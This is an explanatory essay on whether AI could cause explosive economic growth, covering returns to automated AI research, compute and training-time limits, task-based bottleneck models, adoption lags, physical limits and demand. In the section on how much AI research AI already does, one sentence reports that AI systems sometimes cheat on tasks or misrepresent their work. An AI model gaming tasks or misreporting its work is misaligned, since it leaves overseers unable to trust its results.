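All these calculations extend past trends to far larger numbers of researchers. AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. In standard models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from one thousand to two thousand or from one billion to two billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible,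 because people can divide research into only so many useful tasks at once. It still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A software explosion would multiply the researchers but not the chips they need for experiments.

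Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If the computing power is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 41 percent. This would in effect halve returns of 1.89, the highest central estimate in the table, to just under 0.95, and progress would slow. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit, so his 49 percent would probably be lower if he included it.

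How much it matters depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at this. But small experiments may miss what works at the largest scale.

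Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that some improvements to algorithms only help when developers also have more computing power for training. In an extreme version of their model, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further improvement adds nothing until developers buy more chips. Some evidence suggests that past progress was of this kind, since algorithms improved faster at large scales than at small ones. But that might be because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that would use them.

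More revenue could pay for more chips, but then the loop would run only as fast as chips could be produced. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops with higher chances would also take longer to get going.

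### How short each round can get

A singularity also requires the rounds of improvement to keep getting shorter. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that automated researchers double computing speed in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years there would have been infinitely many doublings.

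If no round can take less than three months, speed never becomes infinite. The first three doublings still take three and a half years, but only two more happen by the end of year four, for a total improvement of 32-fold. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which is still extremely fast. Three months is a realistic figure for illustration, because Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take that long or longer.

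Ord proves that a singularity is impossible unless the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the improvement in each round. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while if the improvements kept getting larger. The six-year simulation's equations treat feedback as continuous, so its infinite output is best read as a sign of very fast growth. Shorter training runs, or repeated improvements to the same model after training, could reduce the delay, but nobody knows by how much.

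### How much AI research AI already does

AI does a large and growing share of the work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

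The second figure is closer to what the explosion condition measures, though it covers one company's work rather than the whole field's. If AI did 26 percent of software research, software would contribute 0.26 to a sum that has to exceed one. To pass that threshold, AI would also have to do about 11 percent of the work in all the other sectors, or about 15 percent of hardware research alone.

Some evidence suggests that AI can choose what to research as well as write the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could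 complete in hours or days.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argued in July 2026 that there was little evidence that AI agents could carry out open-ended research. Most tests use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. In others, researchers submit AI-written papers to peer review, which is overstretched and partly a matter of luck.

At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some experts saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes the first view. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he wrote that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though probably not at first among the most advanced and expensive models. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out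 months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

Even full automation of AI research might benefit AI research more than the economy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measured acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. Chemists and engineers often have to wait for a physical experiment to show whether an idea works, so AI trained on quick, checkable answers may be less useful to them.

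## Tasks that stay slow and hold back the rest

AI may design a chemistry experiment in seconds, but if the reaction takes a month, the chemist still waits a month. Economists who doubt that AI will bring explosive growth mostly argue from slow steps like this, which Jones calls weak links. People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, partly because someone still has to decide what the computer should calculate.

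The idea predates modern AI. Michael Kremer published the "O-ring" theory of production in 1993. It is named after the space shuttle Challenger's rubber seals, a cheap part whose failure in the cold destroyed the whole shuttle in 1986.

### How tasks combine

Economists express the argument as a task model. Total output depends on many tasks, such as growing wheat, keeping accounts and nursing patients. Firms can use machines or workers for each task, and choose whichever is cheaper. Within a task, the two are perfect substitutes:

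Output of a task = (machines × their productivity at it) + (workers × their productivity at it)

The tasks themselves are poor substitutes for each other. If s is the elasticity of substitution across tasks, total output is:

Y = (a₁ × Y₁^((s−1)/s) + a₂ × Y₂^((s−1)/s) + …)^(s/(s−1))

Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of the tasks, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to one. At s = 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

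1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

If the output of the first task becomes infinite, its term drops to zero. The other terms remain, so total output is still finite.

Suppose 100 workers are split equally between paperwork and care, the two tasks have equal weight, and each worker produces one unit. Total output is 50. New software then makes paperwork staff 100 times as productive. If everyone stays in the same job, output rises to 99, slightly less than double. If 41 of the 50 paperwork staff move to care, it rises to 165.

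Care now employs 91 percent of workers and takes 91 percent of spending, up from half, although carers are no more productive than before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, whose standard example was a string quartet. A piece still takes four musicians as long to play as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has risen, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

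Baumol's cost disease also makes further progress in the fast task less valuable. A second hundredfold improvement in paperwork would raise output from 165 to only 196, and no improvement could raise it above 200.

Computers have followed this pattern. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) compares the rapid growth in computing power with the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers. That share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computers became so cheap that people used far more of them but spent a smaller part of their income on them. The figures come from Bureau of Labor Statistics data published in December 2024, so they exclude most of the recent spending on AI chips.

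### What free work would be worth

The task model also gives a value for making some tasks free. Suppose that people spend a share x of their income on certain tasks, and AI then supplies those tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. In the formula for Y, each task's term is the same fraction of the sum as the task's share of spending. The free tasks' terms vanish, which leaves 1 − x of the sum. If the output of every other task stays the same, total output is multiplied by:

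(1 − x)^(−s/(1−s))

This assumes that the people and machines that used to do the free tasks now produce nothing. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, those tasks get 1/(1 − x) times as many inputs. Total output is then multiplied by:

(1 − x)^(−1/(1−s))

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | s = 0.5, nobody moves | s = 0.5, everyone moves | s = 0.2, nobody moves | s = 0.2, everyone moves |
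|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.005 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 1.8 times | 18 times |

Jones uses the example of software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. This shows that infinite productivity in one industry does not mean infinite wealth. But spending on software is a poor guide to what AI could make cheap, because an AI agent that can write software can often do accounts and legal research as well.

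Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives a broader case. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and this made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result at s = 0.2 if none of the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If they all moved, the gain would be 138 percent.

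So the small figure depends heavily on what displaced workers do. Former accountants might make poor electricians, and extra electricians would need tools and vans, so 138 percent is too high for the first few years. Over a generation, though, people retrain and new workers choose different jobs, so it would be odd to assume that half the economy's inputs stayed idle that long.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, s, matters just as much. Suppose the tasks that account for half of all spending became free. At s = 0.75, output would rise 8-fold if the workers who did those tasks stayed put, and 16-fold if they all moved to the remaining tasks. At s = 1, the other tasks no longer cap output, so making a single task free would be enough to make output infinite.

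### When the model produces a singularity

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old, and apply the task approach to research as well as production. With an elasticity below one, the result depends on what people still have to do:

- If people still do an essential part of both production and research, and ideas keep getting harder to find, there is no singularity. Progress remains tied to people, however good the machines become.
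- If machines do all production but people still make the discoveries, growth can accelerate without a singularity, as in the fully automated economy described earlier.
- If machines do all of both, output becomes infinite at a finite date. More machines do more research, and better technology lets each machine produce more machines. This happens even if ideas keep getting harder to find, because research effort then grows faster than the difficulty.

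If machines do all the research but people are still essential in production, the result depends on the returns to research. At an elasticity of exactly one, partial automation can be enough for explosive growth, as in the condition given earlier.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, summarises the chapter as finding that sectors which are hard to improve keep growth bounded in practice. This is true of an economy where those sectors still depend on people. But the model includes no reason why they must always depend on people, so it cannot show whether a singularity is possible.

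### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the model's main quantities. They released their paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026, after several drafts with differing numbers. The March draft covers US private business from 1950 to 2023, along with farming and four other industries.

In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. Productivity rises later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. They point out that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950.

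To calculate the gain, they needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. For private business, machines' share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

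The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them, which raises output per worker. At s = 0.3, the value in the March draft, taking over 1 percent of the remaining tasks raises the effective productivity of labour by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43 percent. A rate of 1.7 percent therefore adds about 2.4 percent a year.
2. The effective productivity of labour actually grew by 2.3 percent a year. That leaves about −0.1 percent for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of progress.
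3. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must account for the remaining 1.3 points. They received about 35 percent of income, which means their productivity grew about 3.6 points a year faster than people's.
4. Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any new tasks after 1950. By 2023 their work would have become so cheap that their share of income fell from an actual 42 percent to almost nothing. Further improvements would have barely mattered, and 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared.

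The second step gives only an upper limit on how fast people improved, and the third gives only a lower limit on machines' advantage. Both limits depend on the assumption that firms first automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for machines.

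The 87 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at 0.5, implying that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as the AI tool estimated, their advantage over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation explains almost none of the growth.

In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on an AI tool's reading of economic history the key weak link in their results. That draft attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to new automation, while *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The share also depends on how automation is defined. If it includes only the moment a task switches from labor to machines, its contribution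 is zero.

Still, the broad pattern fits Baumol's cost disease well. In 2023 people did only 19 percent of tasks by this measure but received 58 percent of income, because their tasks were the scarce ones.

### Slow growth for 75 years, or infinite income by 2060

Jones and Tonetti then built a model of the future in which automation leads to more automation. The economy invests part of its output in research. New ideas improve machines, so firms use them for more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection.

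One run of the model assumes that AI continues the pattern in private business since 1950. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

| March 2026 draft | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy is like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
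| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Slides Jones presented in May show slightly faster growth in the first case and much faster growth in the second, reaching 13 percent by 2040. An earlier version of the first case had income 19 percent above trend in 2060, rather than 13 percent. These changes are small compared with the gap between the two cases.

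The second case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, which the United States did not sustain afterward. So 2060 is better read as about 40 years after machines everywhere start improving like computers. If that started now, the same path would reach infinite income in the mid-2060s.

One number largely determines whether growth eventually explodes. In the version where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, Jones and Tonetti show that the strength of the feedback is roughly:

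(0.5 + 1.43 × percentage of remaining tasks automated each year) / 3

The 0.5 is people's own improvement, and the 3 is initial growth in total output, including 1 percent population growth. Growth explodes if the result is above one. The result is about 2 with an automation rate of 4 percent and just under one with the historical rate of 1.7 percent. A rate of 1.75 percent would bring it to one. Their exact calculation for the historical case gives 0.95, at which growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year instead of exploding.

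Even the cautious case eventually leads to very fast growth, though it takes more than a century. Jones and Tonetti also ran the model assuming that machines could never do 3 percent of tasks, which ends in very slow growth, and assuming that machines do everything by a finite date, which ends in a growth explosion. All three versions look the same for the first 75 years.

Jones takes a position between the extremes in the 2026 essay. AI could have a profound effect over several decades, with growth perhaps above 5 percent a year once machines have taken over almost every weak link, but the last links will take time. Jones's slides use self-driving cars as the example, since the US defence research agency DARPA held its robot car race more than 20 years ago, in 2005. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. According to *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026),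 a Chinese translation of the essay, Anthropic contacted Jones only after the text had reached proofs.

Weak links could also make AI's harms arrive sooner than its benefits, because raising output a lot requires improving nearly every link, while damaging one can be enough to cause a disaster. Jones gives the example of a criminal using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to break into the financial system.

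### Whether automation could outrun the bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti's slow case assumes that machines will take over tasks about as fast as they have since 1950. In the task model, if capital grows quickly enough to keep labour's share of income steady, output per worker grows at roughly the automation rate divided by 1 − s. At s = 0.3, explosive growth of 30 percent a year would require machines to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate.

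At that pace, people's share of tasks would fall from 19 percent to 3 percent in a decade. Although this is only 16 percent of all tasks, it is a larger proportional fall than the one from 67 to 19 percent, which took 73 years. A single burst of automation would raise growth only while it lasted. If AI automated half of people's remaining tasks within ten years and then stopped, growth would average about 10 percent a year over the decade and then drop back, leaving output at a higher level.

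Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that automation can overcome bottlenecks if it is fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case is an example. The dispute is mainly about how fast automation will be.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could not yet show the effect. It expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade, whereas the slow case implies that this will happen in the 2040s or later.

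The point about the data is good. Engineers who build a machine for one task have to start again for the next, but a general machine could take over many tasks at once, and then the historical rate would be a poor guide. The robot forecast is much more speculative. Bayesian Investor infers it largely from rapid progress on cognitive tasks and expects the remaining hardware problems to be fairly ordinary engineering. Someone who expects the last tasks to be automated slowly would deny that the hardware problems are so ordinary.

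The reply also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, which goes too far because any essential task that improves slowly limits output, whether a person or a machine does it. Bayesian Investor itself expects energy to be a constraint after 2030. The same post argues more convincingly that some of the slowest tasks may not be needed for expansion. An economy could keep building chips, robots and power plants even if nobody automated professional sports. The task model leaves this possibility out because every task in it is essential to all output.

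In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of this dispute to economists' belief that bottlenecks are serious constraints. But economists who accept bottlenecks could still expect fast growth if they thought machines would clear them quickly, so beliefs about the speed of automation matter at least as much.

Markets may help automate the tasks that hold back growth. Because spending moves to whatever stays scarce, firms have the most to gain from automating the scarcest tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where machines get better at a task as they gather data from it. When tasks are poor substitutes, firms direct capital towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. This outweighs Baumol's cost disease, so capital's share of income rises. The result is theoretical, and it would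 be less relevant to a task held back by inadequate robot hands rather than a lack of data.

Epoch AI examined the question with a larger simulation, *GATE* (2025), which combines investment in chips, research on hardware and software, the share of tasks that AI can do, and the cost of expanding capital quickly. Epoch AI found that Baumol's cost disease had weaker effects in GATE than expected. The earlier formulas suggest one possible reason. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of the economy doubles output if no workers change tasks, and output doubles again if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. But GATE's users choose how quickly AI improves, so its results are much better evidence about the effects of fast automation than about whether automation will be fast.

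### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would be a better estimate of how fast machines are taking over tasks. Industry experts could classify the same tasks that the AI tool classified, which would show how reliable its answers are. Economists could then extend the series beyond 2023. In Jones and Tonetti's data, machines took over tasks in the software industry at an average of 3.2 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, and the rate rose substantially over that period. If the rate in private business rose from 1.7 to 4 percent a year, the economy would be close to the fast case. Explosive growth within about a decade would need a rate closer to 17 percent.

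The elasticity is harder to measure. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on estimates for capital and labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and treat these as an upper limit for the elasticity across tasks. Their March draft uses 0.3, while Bayesian Investor, writing in July, gives the paper's value as 0.2. But for AI, the relevant elasticity is between work it can do and work it can't.

*Comment on Barnett 2025*, a forum post, uses an example economy of accounting and bricklaying to illustrate the difficulty. Both trades use some remote and some on-site work. If AI makes remote work cheap, each trade can use more of it, and customers can also spend more on accounting and less on bricklaying. In this example, the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between remote and on-site work depends on both responses, so a study of how individual firms adjust would miss part of it.

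Economists could use spending on AI to test the weak-link argument, but only if they followed a fixed set of tasks. Suppose the price of machine translation fell by 90 percent. If total spending on translation also fell, translation would be a poor substitute for other things, as the argument predicts. Total spending on AI could still rise because AI was taking over new tasks, so that rise would be little evidence of the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

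Economists could also measure what people earn a few years after AI takes over their tasks. This would show whether the formula that assumes these workers stay idle or the one that assumes they move to other tasks is closer to the truth. If AI takes over tasks that use half of the economy's inputs and the elasticity is 0.2, output rises by 19 percent under the first formula and 138 percent under the second.

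Progress on the hardest tasks would be better evidence than GDP growth, which in Jones and Tonetti's slow case looks the same for 75 years whether it ends in stagnation or an explosion. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classes and helping patients with dementia through the night for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. A robot that could rewire an old house for less than an electrician charges would be strong evidence for the faster view.

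## Adoption, demand and physical limits

Even if AI and robots could do all the work, including the tasks that are now bottlenecks, growth might still disappoint. Firms may take decades to reorganise, power stations take years to build, laws can keep machines out of some jobs, and the machines' owners may have nobody to sell to.

Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent a year. They think it extremely unlikely that growth will exceed that in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money on a related claim, because five assumptions would all have to hold:

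1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on human work or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead asked whether any of nine counterarguments would block explosive growth this century once AI can do most work. They thought each one unlikely or very unlikely to do so. The last column of the table gives the effect each would have if it were right.

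| Counterargument | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Effect if right |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Delays growth, or caps output while the rules last |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Caps output or its growth rate |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Delays growth and spreads it out |
| AI that doesn't reliably do what people want | Unlikely | Caps output |
| Statistics that miss the growth | Unlikely | None on actual output |
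| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Caps the growth rate |
| Preference for human-made goods | Very unlikely | Caps output |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | None, but it is a reason for doubt |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely | Caps output |

Even if each of the nine objections is weak, there may be a good chance that at least one is right. If "unlikely" meant 15 percent and "very unlikely" 5 percent, and the objections were independent, that chance would be 64 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are correlated, since AI that could get around one bottleneck could probably get around others, and they settle on about even odds. The same reasoning applies to Moll and Imas's list, since five independent assumptions that each had an 80 percent chance of holding would all hold only 33 percent of the time.

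Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. A 20-year delay would prove Moll and Imas right but hardly affect a forecast for the century. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year for 15 years becomes 51 times as large. If it grows by only 2 percent a year for the first five years and 30 percent for the next ten, it becomes 15 times as large, and reaches 51 times about five years late. If growth is capped at 10 percent a year, the economy becomes only 4.2 times as large in 15 years. If output is capped at ten times today's level, growth is explosive for almost nine years and then stops.

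The research objection depends mostly on the returns discussed earlier. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could pass 30 percent even without better technology, if an AI worker costs about $15,000 and people save at least 20 percent of output. The $15,000 figure excludes robots and depends on how much computing a human brain does. At the high end of estimates for the brain, an AI worker would cost ten times as much, and explosive growth by this route would look unlikely until chips became cheaper.

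### How long firms take to reorganise

Companies have been quicker to try AI than to change how they work. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that about a third of companies had begun to scale up their AI programmes, while most were still experimenting or running pilots. Storm's *Russell's Teapot* cites a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of 6,000 firms in four countries. About 80 percent reported that generative AI had made no measurable difference to jobs or productivity over three years. This suggests that using AI doesn't by itself make a firm more productive. The survey is only weak evidence about what AI will eventually achieve, because for most of that time AI could not do a day's work unaided.

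Electricity had a similar lag. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got much of the benefit only in the 1920s, after their owners had redesigned them around electric motors. Conversable Economist expects AI's effects to take a few decades too, partly because organisations and politics have to change.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, disagrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder expects AI that can do any job to enter the economy more like skilled workers than like cars or trains. A few years of delay in adoption would then matter little, given that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Moll and Imas reject the comparison with new workers. The comparison seems to fit best where a firm can try an agent in one job at a time, and least where the gain comes from redesigning a whole process,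 as it did when factories switched to electricity.

The growth rate depends heavily on how long the transition takes. If full automation raises output 10,000-fold, growth averages 12 percent a year over an 80-year transition, 26 percent over 40 years and 36 percent over 30. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition. Growth would also be uneven. Automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so even a slow transition could end with some years of explosive growth.

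### Energy, land, minerals and construction time

Binder estimated the physical limits on growth by calculating how fast an economy could copy itself if machines did all the work. The calculation uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and similar tables of how much equipment each industry holds. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output could double roughly every year. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

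The first four rows below come from Binder's article and the longer series behind it, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The last two come from Erdil and Besiroglu.

| Limit | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | About four years to double, then two more to double again | Delays growth at the start |
| Construction time | Usually one to two years for a factory, with 168 days among the fastest | Lowers the rate, but output still doubles in well under two years |
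| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Mines need two to three times as much capital | Output doubles in 10.8 months instead of 10.6 |
| Oil | Building a fourfold larger economy uses up most reserves | Forces a switch to other energy |
| Land | 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometres are urban | Caps output at about 67 times today's |
| Sunlight | About a thousand times present energy use | Caps output at about 1,000 times today's |

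The last two rows assume that each unit of output keeps needing as much land and energy as it does now. Even then, output could grow a lot before reaching these limits. But at 30 percent growth a year, output would rise 67-fold in 16 years and a thousandfold in 26, so an economy growing that fast could reach them within a generation.

Electricity is a more immediate limit. Scientific American reports that US data centres used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projects that they will use 325 to 580 by 2028, an increase of 15 to 33 percent a year. In Binder's scenario, the whole electricity supply first doubles in about four years, growing 19 percent a year.

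The calculation could be missing a bottleneck. When readers asked about chip factories, Binder doubted that they would hold back growth, but he had not investigated in detail and conceded that a larger sector in the tables might be hiding the problem. Growth in robots would also start from a low rate. Davidson and Hadshar note in *The Industrial Explosion* that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, which is only 12 percent growth a year. A forum introduction to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, objects more broadly that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

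Past growth gives a rough idea of how often new bottlenecks appear. Erdil and Besiroglu write that growth sped up about thirtyfold after the beginning of agriculture before population growth became a bottleneck. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the real chance is lower, partly because China has already sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent.

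### Laws, and the profits from changing them

Some tasks could stay with people because the law requires it, as when a doctor must approve every treatment, because AI needs constant supervision, or because customers insist on a human therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case leaves 25 percent of tasks to people, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one third. Output then rises eightfold if all displaced workers move to those tasks, and only doubles if none do. An eightfold rise over a decade is 23 percent a year, which falls short of explosive growth. With their preferred elasticity of 0.7 and only 10 percent of tasks left to people, output could rise about 2,000-fold.

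Models often leave out rules that slow AI adoption. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* found that growth in its GATE simulation could exceed 20 percent a year once AI had automated just 30 percent of tasks. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions, which may matter most if AI improves gradually.

The usual reply is that very high returns would create pressure to remove any limit. Binder argues that if one US state banned robots, factories would move to a neighboring state. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, so governments would find it hard to hold back. Erdil and Besiroglu cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers frequently got both out between the 1780s and the 1840s, and Parliament eventually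 repealed the bans. This example is weaker evidence about rules such as those on doctors, because a hospital would have to break them every day, while a smuggler needed to get a design out only once.

Permits for power plants are a limit that lawmakers can change. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* concludes that the United States can technically supply the extra gas and power plants that data centres need in the near term, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Data centre companies have fairly good ways around these obstacles. They can lobby for faster permits, pay the neighbours or build somewhere else. But some people profit from scarcity and so have a reason to defend it. In many expensive cities, homeowners have kept restrictions on building for decades, even though a permit to build is worth a great deal. Permits therefore look more like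 a delay, possibly a long one, than a permanent cap.

Changing the law cannot increase the amount of oil in the ground, but high returns could pay for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Binder estimates that an economy running on these would take closer to two years than one to double in size. Limited oil would therefore slow growth rather than cap output, provided there is a workable substitute. Electricity can replace oil for most uses.

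### Whether anyone would buy the output

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the demand problem with an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Machines take over both jobs, so the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners want 200 units in total, but the machines could make 10,000, so 98 percent of their capacity stands idle and nobody has a reason to build more.

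Investment could replace consumer demand for a while. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most of the output is machinery, materials and factories used to make more of the same. One reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that owners might keep expanding to win an arms race or to remake the world to suit their ideology. That is possible, but most companies build factories because they expect to eventually sell something.

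There is also a lot of unmet demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every 20 months would take about five and a half years to grow tenfold. But people can buy this output only if they have an income from wages, ownership or public transfers. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle notes that Anthropic's extreme scenario combines 15.4 percent growth with unemployment of 12 percent overall and 18 percent among cognitive workers. Coyle complains that almost all economic studies of AI are about how much it could help produce, and few are about what people would want it for.

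### Borrowing, crashes and cyberattacks

Technology companies are already investing as if the demand will come, though their managers could be wrong. According to *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), five of these companies spent $380 billion in 2025 and about twice that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* explains that if this spending is rational, productivity in the AI sector must rise by about 170 percent, which would add 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The brief considers the low end the most useful benchmark. If productivity doesn't rise enough, Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns, the spending could be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

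The largest technology companies' capital spending has been catching up with the cash from their operations, so they would have to fund further increases from savings, loans or new investors. Financing can also be circular, for example when a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a customer.

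A crash would probably delay growth rather than end it. After the telecoms crash of 2001, fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and other companies later used them. AI chips lose their value much sooner, so a long slump would leave less equipment worth using.

Repeated cyberattacks could do more lasting damage than a single loss. In the earlier model of full automation, the fast economy grows by 35 percent a year. If attacks destroyed another 5 percent of its capital every year, growth would fall to 30 percent. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would recover from a single loss of a tenth of its output in about five months, compared with more than five years at 2 percent growth. Only a disaster that destroyed the ability to rebuild would cap output permanently.

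Fear of attacks may slow growth more than the attacks themselves. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because of the model's hacking abilities.

### What GDP leaves out

AI could make people much better off without a matching rise in GDP. If someone uses a free AI system to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant $300, measured spending falls by $300 even though the return still gets done. If a household buys a $20,000 robot that cooks and cleans for ten years, GDP includes the purchase of the robot but not the cooking and cleaning it does.

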